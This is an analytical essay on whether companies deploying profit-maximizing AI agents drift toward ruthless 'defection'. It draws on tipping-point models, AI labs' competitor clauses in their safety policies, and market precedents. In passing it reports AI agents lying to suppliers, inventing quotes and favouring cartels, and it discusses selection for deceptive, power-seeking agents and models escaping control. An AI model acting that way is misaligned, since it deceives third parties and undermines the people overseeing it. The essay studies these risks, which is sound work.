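Their answer depends on *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates on its own if

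(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score, and estimate that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency adds 0.065 points. On the scale used in the formula, the last term is then 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

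To estimate how close companies are to self-sustaining acceleration, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Multiplying that by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of 0.56, a little over half the level required.

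If two companies have equal staff and computers but one has better algorithms, and neither learns from the other, the feedback strength determines whether the lead lasts. Below 1, the leader's algorithms improve at a slower rate than the follower's, because the remaining improvements are harder to find, and the percentage gap narrows. Above 1, the leader improves faster and the gap widens. The current estimate is below 1, which implies that a head start in research fades unless the leader also keeps spending more.

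The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, and faster engineering speeds up only part of research. In another survey, by METR, technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2 to 4% a point over the same 16 points. But an average over the period may understate the present effect, which seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

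In a second, slower loop, better models bring in revenue that pays for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but don't estimate its strength. A rough estimate can be made from AI companies' revenue, which has about tripled each year, and the 16-point gain, which took about 15 months. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, this loop would be about as strong as the research loop, and the two together would slightly exceed 1. If better models caused only a quarter of the growth, the total would stay below 1. Much of the industry's spending comes from investors rather than revenue, which weakens the link for any one company.

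An acceleration could also stop after it had begun if research ran short of computers for experiments or of good data. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots in an orchard that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. Still, in a note on the larger paper, METR (2026) reports that the two of its researchers who co-wrote it don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

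Whether an early lead compounds also depends on how long a better model takes to speed up research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay, including the time to test, train and deploy the model's successor. If the delay is a year and rivals catch up in four months, they will have the better model too before the leader benefits from it.

Even a strong research loop would directly benefit only companies that build models, since the snack shop's agent can't train its successor. The models may also improve mainly at tasks with quick, clear feedback, such as making AI code run faster, without getting much better at finding customers. So for most defectors, the fastest compounding happens at their suppliers, which sell the improved models to everyone.

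### Whether competition favors ruthlessness in the long run

Defection can spread through a market even if no defector stays ahead for long. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will favor selfish AI agents in this way. Selection can happen without genes, as long as there are variants that get copied and some do better than others. Companies will give agents different goals and limits, then copy the agents that perform best. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and it does better when it uses them, though it may rarely do so. Because software can go through many generations quickly, agents that deceive people and seek power could soon become common.

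A company that deploys a maximizing agent loses its lead once its rivals copy it, but every company in the market is then running such an agent. If the first company had reached 13% of the market before its rivals caught up, it would have gained little.

The argument's weak point is the claim that an agent with more options does better. This is true if nobody treats the agent differently for having them. A supplier who knows that an agent may invent quotes can demand payment in advance or refuse to negotiate. Companies and builders also decide which agents to copy, and they can select against traits that lose them money or cause trouble. Opus 5.5, for example, rejected the cartels that Opus 5 had favored but still lied to suppliers, so the selection was only partly in the right direction. Hendrycks calls his scenario speculative and proposes ways to prevent it, including limits on what agents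 may do and institutions that reward cooperation.

Paul Christiano gives a reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose AI systems with bad goals control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. If people split into 99 equal groups and each copies whatever the AI does to gain influence, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI. People would keep 99% of the influence and could decide later how to use it. If such copying is possible, having worse goals gives an actor no advantage in gaining influence.

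The assumption works well for strategies such as investing, hiring or buying better software. But if the defector's advantage comes from lying to suppliers, a restrained company can copy it only by lying too. Christiano doesn't claim that the assumption is strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, an actor that doesn't mind a disaster can take risks that others won't. But he also notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm without copying it.

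*Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, a reply to this line of argument, uses a small game to show how recklessness can win. Player A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both players. If A passes, B has the same three options, but the button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning. Both players value their own victory at 3 and ruin at 0, but A values B's victory at 2, while B values A's at 0.

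If A passes, B will press the button, because B expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing and only 1.5 from passing. A would then expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If A pressed the button itself, it would expect 1.8, but surrendering gives it 2, so it surrenders. A had the same button as B and the first chance to press it, but lost because it preferred its rival's victory to the risk of ruining both. A company that cares about its industry's survival could be in the same position against a reckless competitor, although few business rivalries put both companies at risk of ruin.

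The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops the pessimistic side in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes arms races from a harder problem, in which some competitors have values that help them win. In an arms race, both sides would be better off with fewer weapons, so they have a reason to agree on limits if they can trust each other to keep them. His extreme example of the harder problem is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as it can, and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. It has no reason to accept a truce, because it sacrifices nothing it cares about by competing.

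Carlsmith also gives examples closer to ordinary business, such as a competitor willing to lie and cheat when its rivals aren't. Snack shops caught in a price war that hurts all of them could agree on a truce, as far as competition law allows. They couldn't make that deal with an owner who wanted the biggest chain in the country no matter what it took. They would need someone with the power to restrain that owner.

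In his talk, Carlsmith is just as concerned about what such power might do. An authority strong enough to suppress every dangerous competitor could become tyrannical, or could protect established companies and stop anyone from trying something new. One commenter thinks he overstates the need for such an authority, at least in space. The commenter sees about an 80% chance that defending a galaxy is easier than conquering it, in which case locusts couldn't take what others already hold. On that estimate, letting them compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of such confident estimates about space warfare. In a market, an established company can defend itself only if customers have a reason to stay, and a defector that offers them lower prices at a third party's expense gives them a reason to leave.

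## When do rivals have to follow a defector?

A defector that wins customers with lower prices makes restraint less profitable for its rivals, but they may not need to copy it at once. In a market of fifty companies, one defector might take so little business from each of the others that holding back still pays, while thirty might leave a restrained company with hardly any customers.

The economist Thomas Schelling studied choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). One of his examples was hockey players, who went without helmets out of vanity and because many believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player told Newsweek that this was foolish, but that he wore no helmet because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. After a hockey stick injured Teddy Green's brain, another player, Don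 Awrey, announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anybody said, but he didn't, as Schelling noted Boston television viewers knew.

### A market that can settle in two ways

Schelling considered choices between two options, where the payoff from each depends only on how many other people choose it. Suppose each company in a market uses either bounded or maximizing agents, and n is the share that has already defected. With invented figures, a restrained company earns 10 − 8n million dollars a year and a defector earns 8 − 3n. The advantage of defecting is the difference between them:

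(8 − 3n) − (10 − 8n) = −2 + 5n.

It is zero when n = 0.4, so the tipping point is 40%.

| Share already defecting | Restrained company earns | Defector earns | Advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| 20% | 8.4 | 7.4 | −1.0 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 6.2 | +1.0 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 5.0 | +3.0 |

Whether rivals gain by following defectors can depend on how many companies defect at once. If 20% defect, each defector would earn more by switching back, and the market returns to bounded agents. If 60% defect in the same market, the others gain by joining them, until every company earns $5 million, down from $10 million at the start.

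The −2 is a lone defector's loss and corresponds to G − D − rH in the earlier condition. A fine of $1 million a year on each defector makes the advantage −3 + 5n and raises the tipping point to 60%. If the fine is $3 million, defecting never pays, however many companies do it. But if better agents add $2 million to the gain, the advantage becomes 5n, and a single defector is enough to tip the market.

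Once everyone has defected, reversing the change takes a large group. Companies that go back to bounded agents together each earn more than $5 million if they make up over 37.5% of the market, so the move can pay even if nobody else joins. But until the group exceeds 60%, each member could earn still more by leaving. Above 60%, the remaining defectors gain by joining. Schelling described both stages, a coalition large enough to benefit its own members and a larger one that brings in everybody else.

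Some markets have no tipping point. If the advantage were 1 + 5n, each company would gain by defecting even if nobody else had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the short race with a 60% risk of disaster is an example. According to Schelling, people in that position need something like coercion or an enforceable contract. In a market with two stable outcomes, it may be enough for companies to expect one another to hold back, because then none has a reason to defect.

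A company can also misjudge how many others have defected. If 10% have but it believes half have, it will expect to gain $0.5 million by defecting and will instead lose $1.5 million. If enough rivals make the same mistake, the true share passes 40% and they do gain by defecting. Companies that deploy agents could easily make this mistake, because they can see a competitor's prices but not the instructions its agent received. A competitor with low prices may have bought a better model rather than defected.

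In Schelling's comparison, a person may want a gun only if most other people carry one, but can't tell how many do if the guns are concealed. He suggested that reliable weapons checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons.

### Ten companies with different thresholds

Schelling assumed that everyone faces the same payoffs. In practice, one company might defect as soon as a single rival does, while another holds out until it is nearly alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter included this variation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, the point where the advantages of joining in begin to outweigh the disadvantages.

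Suppose each of ten companies defects once a certain number of the others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The company with a threshold of 0 defects first. The company with a threshold of 1 then follows, which brings in the company with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have defected.

If one company's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first company still defects, but the others all need to see at least two defectors, so nobody follows. The market ends with one defector instead of ten, even though the other nine thresholds are unchanged.

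Granovetter imagined two almost identical crowds of 100 people on the verge of a riot, only one of which goes on to riot. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He warned that it is risky to infer people's dispositions from what a group ends up doing. Likewise, two industries may have equally scrupulous managers, yet nearly every firm may follow a defector in one and almost none in the other.

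The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

where r(t) is the share that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share with thresholds at or below x. The process stops where F(r) = r. When Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters rose only to about six as the standard deviation grew to 12.2. Just past that point it jumped to nearly 100.

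Whether defection spreads also depends on chance. If each of ten companies is equally likely to have any threshold from 0 to 9, there is a 35% probability that none has a threshold of 0, so nobody defects, and a 13% probability that one company defects and nobody follows. Almost half of such industries would therefore end with no more than one defector.

A company may also watch one rival more closely than the rest. In the market that stopped at one defector, a company with a threshold of 2 would follow if the defector were its main competitor and it counted that competitor as two companies. The whole chain would then start again. But close ties can also break a chain. When Granovetter simulated a crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 and gave friends extra weight, the most common result was usually a single rioter rather than all 100 people rioting.

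The basic model assumes that nobody who joins a riot ever leaves it, which makes defection look more contagious than it may be. A real defector might lose money or face a scandal, and go back to bounded agents before the next company has decided whether to follow. Whether the chain continues depends on whether rivals respond before the first defector fails. It also depends heavily on the second company to move, so a regulator who knew the thresholds could stop the chain by restraining that company alone.

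### Competitor clauses in AI safety policies

Few companies announce what would make them follow a competitor, but some AI builders have come close in their published safety frameworks. These documents list dangerous capabilities that a model might develop and the safeguards the company will then apply. They cover precautions against catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, rather than the goals that deployers give to agents. They are still among the clearest written evidence of how companies plan to respond when a rival is less careful.

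*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. *Marginal risk* is the amount a model adds to existing risk. If a competitor has released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, a company can argue that relaxing its own safeguards adds little marginal risk.

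Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has let the company lower its safety requirements in a risk area if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system in that area without comparable safeguards. The system must have High or Critical capability, OpenAI's two levels of danger. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering its requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid what it calls "a race to the bottom on safety", it must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

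Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause, and quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust" its requirements. The conditions come immediately after that statement in OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under these conditions, OpenAI could not use the clause in secret without breaking its own policy.

The last condition also limits how far standards can fall. Suppose five companies have safeguards worth 80 points, a sixth has safeguards worth 40, and the five all adopt OpenAI's clause. Each of the five could drop to 41, a fall of almost half, but no lower, because the least careful company sets the limit. This is close to what Williams and colleagues fear when they write that a single defector could trigger a rapid downward shift.

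They also doubt that companies can make the judgment the clause requires. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections while still working out whether the model needed them, and it would know far less about a competitor's model. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities, or underestimates its safeguards, could lower its own standards when the rival hasn't defected.

Even with perfect information, the argument holds only for some risks. It is strongest for a terrorist who could switch to the less protected model. It fails if the terrorist doesn't know about that model or gains from using both. It also fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. If each of two unsafe models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline would struggle to persuade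 a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

### How Anthropic's pledge became conditional

Anthropic loosened its rules in stages. Williams and colleagues trace the earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy and the changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Date | Company | What the company would do in response to others |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
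| October 2024 | Anthropic | Consider lower safeguards if another developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Perhaps make its own protocols depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Consider lower safeguards if a rival's were not comparable, subject to conditions |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Drop the February sentence, but still allow weaker security where public models of similar ability have it |
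| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drop its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards |

Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new version of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on February 24 with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reported, as did others, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. With such a lead, it could pause without necessarily letting a less careful company overtake it. Version 3.4, dated July 8, still had an appendix on competitors.

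GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's main reason for easing its safety restrictions as a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic slowed down and others did not, less responsible companies could take the lead. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

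This was more candid than the earlier policies. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues suspected that companies feared losing ground to competitors, but noted that no safety framework gave this as a reason.

Critics objected less to the reasoning than to the change in what Anthropic had promised. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that the old policy read as an unconditional commitment, and that Anthropic could have said from the start if it meant to hold back only when others did. This matters for tipping because an unconditional promise sets a company's threshold for following so high that no number of defectors can reach it, and rivals can rely on that when they decide what to do. A conditional promise doesn't give them that assurance.

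### Pledges to hold back

In September 2026 several companies moved the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

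Matching works like a threshold in reverse, since one company's restraint made it easier for another to hold back. Embedded evaluators also resemble Schelling's weapons checks. If they can report what they find, rivals will have less need to guess at one another's safeguards, and less chance to use a wrong guess to justify lowering their own.

However, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He is in effect arguing that companies will hold back when it is in their own interest. That works only where the company itself would bear enough of the harm from not holding back.

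Two weeks later Meta joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The accord has no legal force. Zuckerberg could sign it without changing his mind, because an audit doesn't require a company to slow down. On October 4, President Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

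The clearest restraint OpenAI had carried out by December 2026 was pausing training, which it did in response to its own incidents rather than to a rival's pledge. The first pause came a month before Amodei's essay, and OpenAI kept releasing new models that autumn. A promise to admit evaluators may change what rivals expect, but it restrains a company only once the evaluators are working and can report what they see.

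### Copying a defector or citing one

If a company lowers its standards to follow a rival, the rival's standards should have fallen first, and the company should be able to name the rival and say what it did. OpenAI's clause would produce this evidence because it would require OpenAI to confirm the rival's lapse and announce its own change.

Anthropic's rewrite looks different because its main argument was about what would happen if it paused and others did not, rather than about a particular rival that had abandoned its safeguards. On paper, OpenAI also required safeguards during development for its most dangerous category of models, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic may still have been right that its rivals would not stop. In a market with a tipping point, a company that expects most of its rivals to defect has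 good reason to move early. But a company that simply found its pledge inconvenient could have given the same explanation.

Anthropic's other decisions count somewhat against that less charitable reading. It kept the pledge for more than two years, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 before it was sure they were necessary, and made its September commitment on evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The September commitment is compatible with the executive's remark about unilateral commitments, despite seeming to contradict it, because evaluators may be a small burden, whereas a company that pauses for a long time could lose its place in the market. The same company can therefore have a much lower threshold for abandoning a pause than for abandoning evaluators.

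The spread of the clauses themselves looks more like imitation, though the clauses only permit a company to follow a defector. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and by April 2025 five more companies had published frameworks with some reference to competitors' or other available models. The timing fits a chain like Granovetter's, but it also fits six companies reaching the same convenient idea separately. The references at Microsoft and Amazon are vague enough that they might never lead either company to lower a safeguard.

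Once a rival has defected, a company that was always going to defect looks the same as one that defected only because its rival did. Their attitudes to regulation may help to distinguish them. A company that lowers its standards only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds them all, like the hockey player who would have worn a helmet if the league had insisted. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to press the US government to act if it lowered its safeguards, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The companies risk little by taking these positions while no such rule is close to passing. Supporting a specific bill that would slow their own next model would be stronger evidence that they want a binding rule.

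## How often do races to the bottom happen?

Nobody can say how often competition drags standards down, because nobody has a complete list of the standards that companies and governments could have lowered to stay competitive. Researchers have closely studied several well-known cases, and in some of them standards held or rose. Many people still assume that competition generally lowers standards until a government steps in. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its pledge to pause, giving as its main reason that competition would punish a company that held back alone.

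### States that compete for companies

A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever its headquarters are, and that state's law then governs what its managers owe its shareholders. Most public companies choose Delaware. In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that states were weakening their laws to attract more incorporations and the fees and taxes they brought. Managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, so states had a reason to offer laws that suited managers. Later commentators called this a race to the bottom, according to a history of the debate by the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative.

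Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by laws that let managers take advantage of shareholders. A low share price makes it harder to raise money and easier for an outsider to buy the company and replace its managers. Romano, a law professor at Yale, became one of the best-known defenders of this view.

The more shares managers own, the more they lose from a low share price. If they own 5% of the company and a lax law is worth $5 million to them, they gain from it as long as it lowers the company's value by less than $100 million. Here r, the share of the harm that falls on whoever causes it, is 5%. But managers can't impose such a law on an existing company on their own, because shareholders have to approve a move to another state.

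Share prices generally rise by about 1% when companies announce that they will reincorporate in another state, according to Kahan's *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (2023). This fits Winter's view, but it also fits a milder version of Cary's, because shareholders can vote down the worst moves and the studies leave out companies that should have moved and didn't. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (2018).

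Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns compared mergers in which a Delaware company bought a company from another state with mergers in the opposite direction, and found statistically indistinguishable returns. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), they concluded that both sides of the debate rest on false assumptions about Delaware's law. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) put the average share price change for 47 companies that announced a move at −0.22%. With so few companies, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1% to a gain of 0.6%.

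The two sides also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Lucian Bebchuk, the best-known recent critic of state competition, thinks companies choose a law that harms shareholders only if the harm isn't too large compared with what managers gain. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who defend state competition, accept that managers regularly choose rules that protect them from takeovers at the company's expense.

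It isn't clear that the states ever raced. Kahan and Ehud Kamar argue that only Delaware actively competes for public companies, because most other states would earn little even if they attracted many of them. Rhee (2023), in *The Irrelevance of Delaware Corporate Law*, denies that states ever competed on the quality of their laws. Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani argue that other states see no point in trying, because Delaware would quickly copy any improvement and companies would stay for its familiar law and large body of past rulings. A defector's rivals may likewise be able to copy it so fast that defecting isn't worth the trouble, but only if they can see what it did.

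Nevada, the closest thing to a defector, has found a profitable niche without the whole market following it. In 2003 it raised its maximum annual tax on companies from $85 to $11,100, and it attracts some companies that want extremely lax law. According to Kahan, it has about 6 to 7% of the companies that incorporate outside their home state. *Explaining Delaware's Dominance* (2025) describes how most public companies still choose Delaware's broader duties, even though other states also offer clear-cut rules that sharply limit courts' review of managers' decisions.

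Shareholders are better able than most to resist a bad law, since they vote on it and can refuse to buy the shares. Workers and creditors usually have no vote, and a study of share prices can't show whether a law that benefits shareholders harms them. So the evidence on charters is reassuring about investors but is of very little use for judging the effects on third parties.

### Polluting factories and clean cars

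Pollution is a harder test because it harms people who may never deal with the polluter. If strict rules push dirty factories to places with lax rules, governments may weaken their own rules to keep the jobs. Economists call the places that attract these factories *pollution havens*.

Pollution havens exist, but they explain only a modest part of trade. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, 2008) examined 130 US manufacturing industries and their trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the average industry, those costs accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade. Most manufacturers spend much more on labor, materials and transport than on pollution control, so lax rules are rarely reason enough to move.

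There is little sign of a general collapse in standards either. Joseph Shapiro and Reed Walker (2018), in *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?*, report that air pollution from US factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output grew. Most of the fall came from making the same products more cleanly rather than from moving dirty production abroad, and they attribute it mainly to tighter regulation. Investors had not forced the change, because polluters' share prices fell only by about as much as the law cost them. Local pollution harms voters, which gives their government a reason to act that a foreign government lacks.

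Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the *California effect* in *Trading Up* (1995). US law lets California set stricter car emissions rules than the rest of the country, and other states may adopt California's rules. Carmakers have to meet those rules to sell in any of these states, and may then find it cheaper to build every car to the same standard.

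A car company that must sell clean cars in a strict market will build only clean cars if making the rest of its cars clean costs less than making a separate, dirtier version. Suppose a clean car costs $100 more to build, a separate version costs $50 million a year, and the company sells 700,000 cars a year. If the strict market takes 300,000 of them, making the other 400,000 clean costs $40 million, so the company builds one version. If the strict market takes only 100,000, making the other 600,000 clean costs $60 million, so the company builds two. Each state that adopts California's rule reduces the number of cars sold outside the strict market, which makes a single clean version more attractive.

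A company that has already paid to make its cars cleaner also has a reason to support strict rules elsewhere, since those rules burden its rivals more. Vogel describes how German carmakers, which already met American standards, backed stricter rules in Europe while French and Italian carmakers resisted.

The California effect depends on *market access*, a government's power to keep out products that don't meet its rules. California can bar a car that pollutes too much, but it has much less power to bar a clean car because the factory that made it pollutes. The effect is therefore stronger for rules about products than for rules about how companies make them. Regulators also have to be able to check whether products comply. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. For several years,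 the emissions rules had little effect on how much those cars polluted on the road.

### Petrol stations that learned not to compete

Pricing software is a closer precedent for maximizing agents. It tries to maximize a company's profit, and its developers report that most users let it run without human intervention (Clark and Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2023). It became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Germany already required stations to report every price change in real time so that drivers could find cheap fuel, and the same data let the software track every competitor.

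In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied the prices of every German gas station from 2016 to 2018. No public record showed which stations used pricing software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to a nearby rival. Most of these abrupt changes came in mid-2017. Stations that adopt the software may also have better managers, so the researchers estimated its effect using the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, which depends partly on support from headquarters.

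| Stations in the area | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

Estimates of the increase in margins differ between versions of the study. Assad and her colleagues estimated 28% in a 2020 working paper, while Clark and Ershov's summary of the final version gives almost 40% for markets with two or three stations where all of them adopt. In the published article by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), margins still rise only if every station adopts. Where both stations in a pair adopted, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

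Margins didn't begin to rise until about a year after the software spread, which suggests that the software needed time to learn. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts the whole process at a couple of years.

The software seems to have learned that price cuts don't pay. Where both stations used it, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. For example, a station that sells 10,000 litres a day at a margin of 12 cents a litre earns €1,200 a day. If a 2-cent cut brought in 50% more customers, it would earn €1,500. But if the rival matched the cut within an hour, the station would gain only about €12, then earn €1,000 a day until prices recovered. Fast matching therefore makes a cut unattractive even without an agreement between the stations.

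However, Brown and MacKay show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that prices can rise without collusion when some companies update their prices faster than others. Slower online retailers charged roughly 10 to 30% more than the fastest one for the same products.

Both stations earned more, so this was not a race to the bottom between them. A station that adopted the software alone did not clearly gain, although an average for the two stations could hide a shift of profit from one to the other. Margins rose only once every station had adopted it, so the tipping point was as high as it could be. Drivers paid the higher prices and couldn't easily go elsewhere, because all the nearby stations had raised theirs. Clark and Ershov note that most competition laws do not forbid companies to adopt such software separately, without communicating, so the law offered drivers little help.

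Regulators can make matters worse by restricting the wrong thing. In April 2026 Germany limited stations to one price increase a day. Over the following weeks, petrol margins rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, more than the software had added for pairs of stations, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026). The effect was strongest at the start, and diesel margins didn't change significantly.

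### Racing for millionths of a second

Financial markets have had automated competitors for longer. Some trading firms profit from being the first to react when a price changes. For example, a fund in New York and a futures contract in Chicago may follow the same share index. When the price in Chicago jumps, the offers in New York are briefly out of date, and the first trader to reach them can buy at the old price.

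Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that the median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds by 2011, while the profit from each one hardly changed. Competition had raised the speed a trader needed without reducing what the fastest could win, so every firm had to keep buying faster cables and computers. In their model, all the firms would be better off if none invested, but each gains by investing if the others hold back.

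Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured the races using 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in the fall of 2015. These messages include failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. Each share in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had about one race a minute, and the races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

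The races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms won over 80% of them, according to Aquilina and colleagues. The average race was worth only half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can move, but together the races were worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Market designs that ended the races would cut by 17% what investors pay to be able to trade at any moment.

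This cost falls on other investors at a rate of roughly 0.5 basis points, or £50 on £1 million of trading. That would be hard to spot on a single trade and is too little to make a pension fund change how it trades. The total harm is large, but the firms that cause it bear hardly any of it because no investor loses enough to act.

### Knight Capital and the race after its collapse

On August 1, 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (2013). Employees had installed new code incorrectly, which triggered a defective function that the firm had left in its system for years. The system no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

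Knight lost more than $460 million that morning, about $10 million a minute. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires trading firms to have safeguards against such errors. The loss was 38 times as large as the fine and came 14 months earlier.

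The SEC faulted Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it, and for failing to tie the affected account to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure. Knight's software was faulty rather than maximizing, but those exposure limits are the kind of bound that defines a bounded agent.

The losses took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The failure was self-limiting because the losses were immediate and severe and didn't depend on a victim's complaint. Even so, the race for speed continued. Getco, a high-frequency trading firm, bought Knight for $1.4 billion, according to the blog post *Knight Capital to Pay $12 Million Fine* (2013), and the races Aquilina and colleagues measured in London took place three years after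 the collapse.

Other firms learned from the losses to check their software, but the losses did not reduce the reward for being fastest. In the race model, restrained companies do better if they inherit what a reckless rival loses, but here a competitor in the same speed race took over the failed firm. If trading firms responded with better safeguards, they would have protected themselves from a similar loss, but others would still have paid the £50 cost on a £1 million trade.

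### Which conditions carry over to maximizing agents?

Standards held up best where the people harmed could refuse to deal with the company or vote for a rule that bound it. In the petrol and trading cases, they could do neither. The table shows how far each condition applies to companies that deploy maximizing agents.

| Condition | Example | Does it hold for maximizing agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims set the company's terms | Shareholders and charters | Yes for investors, partly for customers, rarely for third parties |
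| A large market can refuse the product | Clean cars in California | For models, perhaps; for a deployer's instructions, hardly |
| Outsiders can check the standard | Emissions tests, until Volkswagen cheated | Poorly, since agents' instructions are private |
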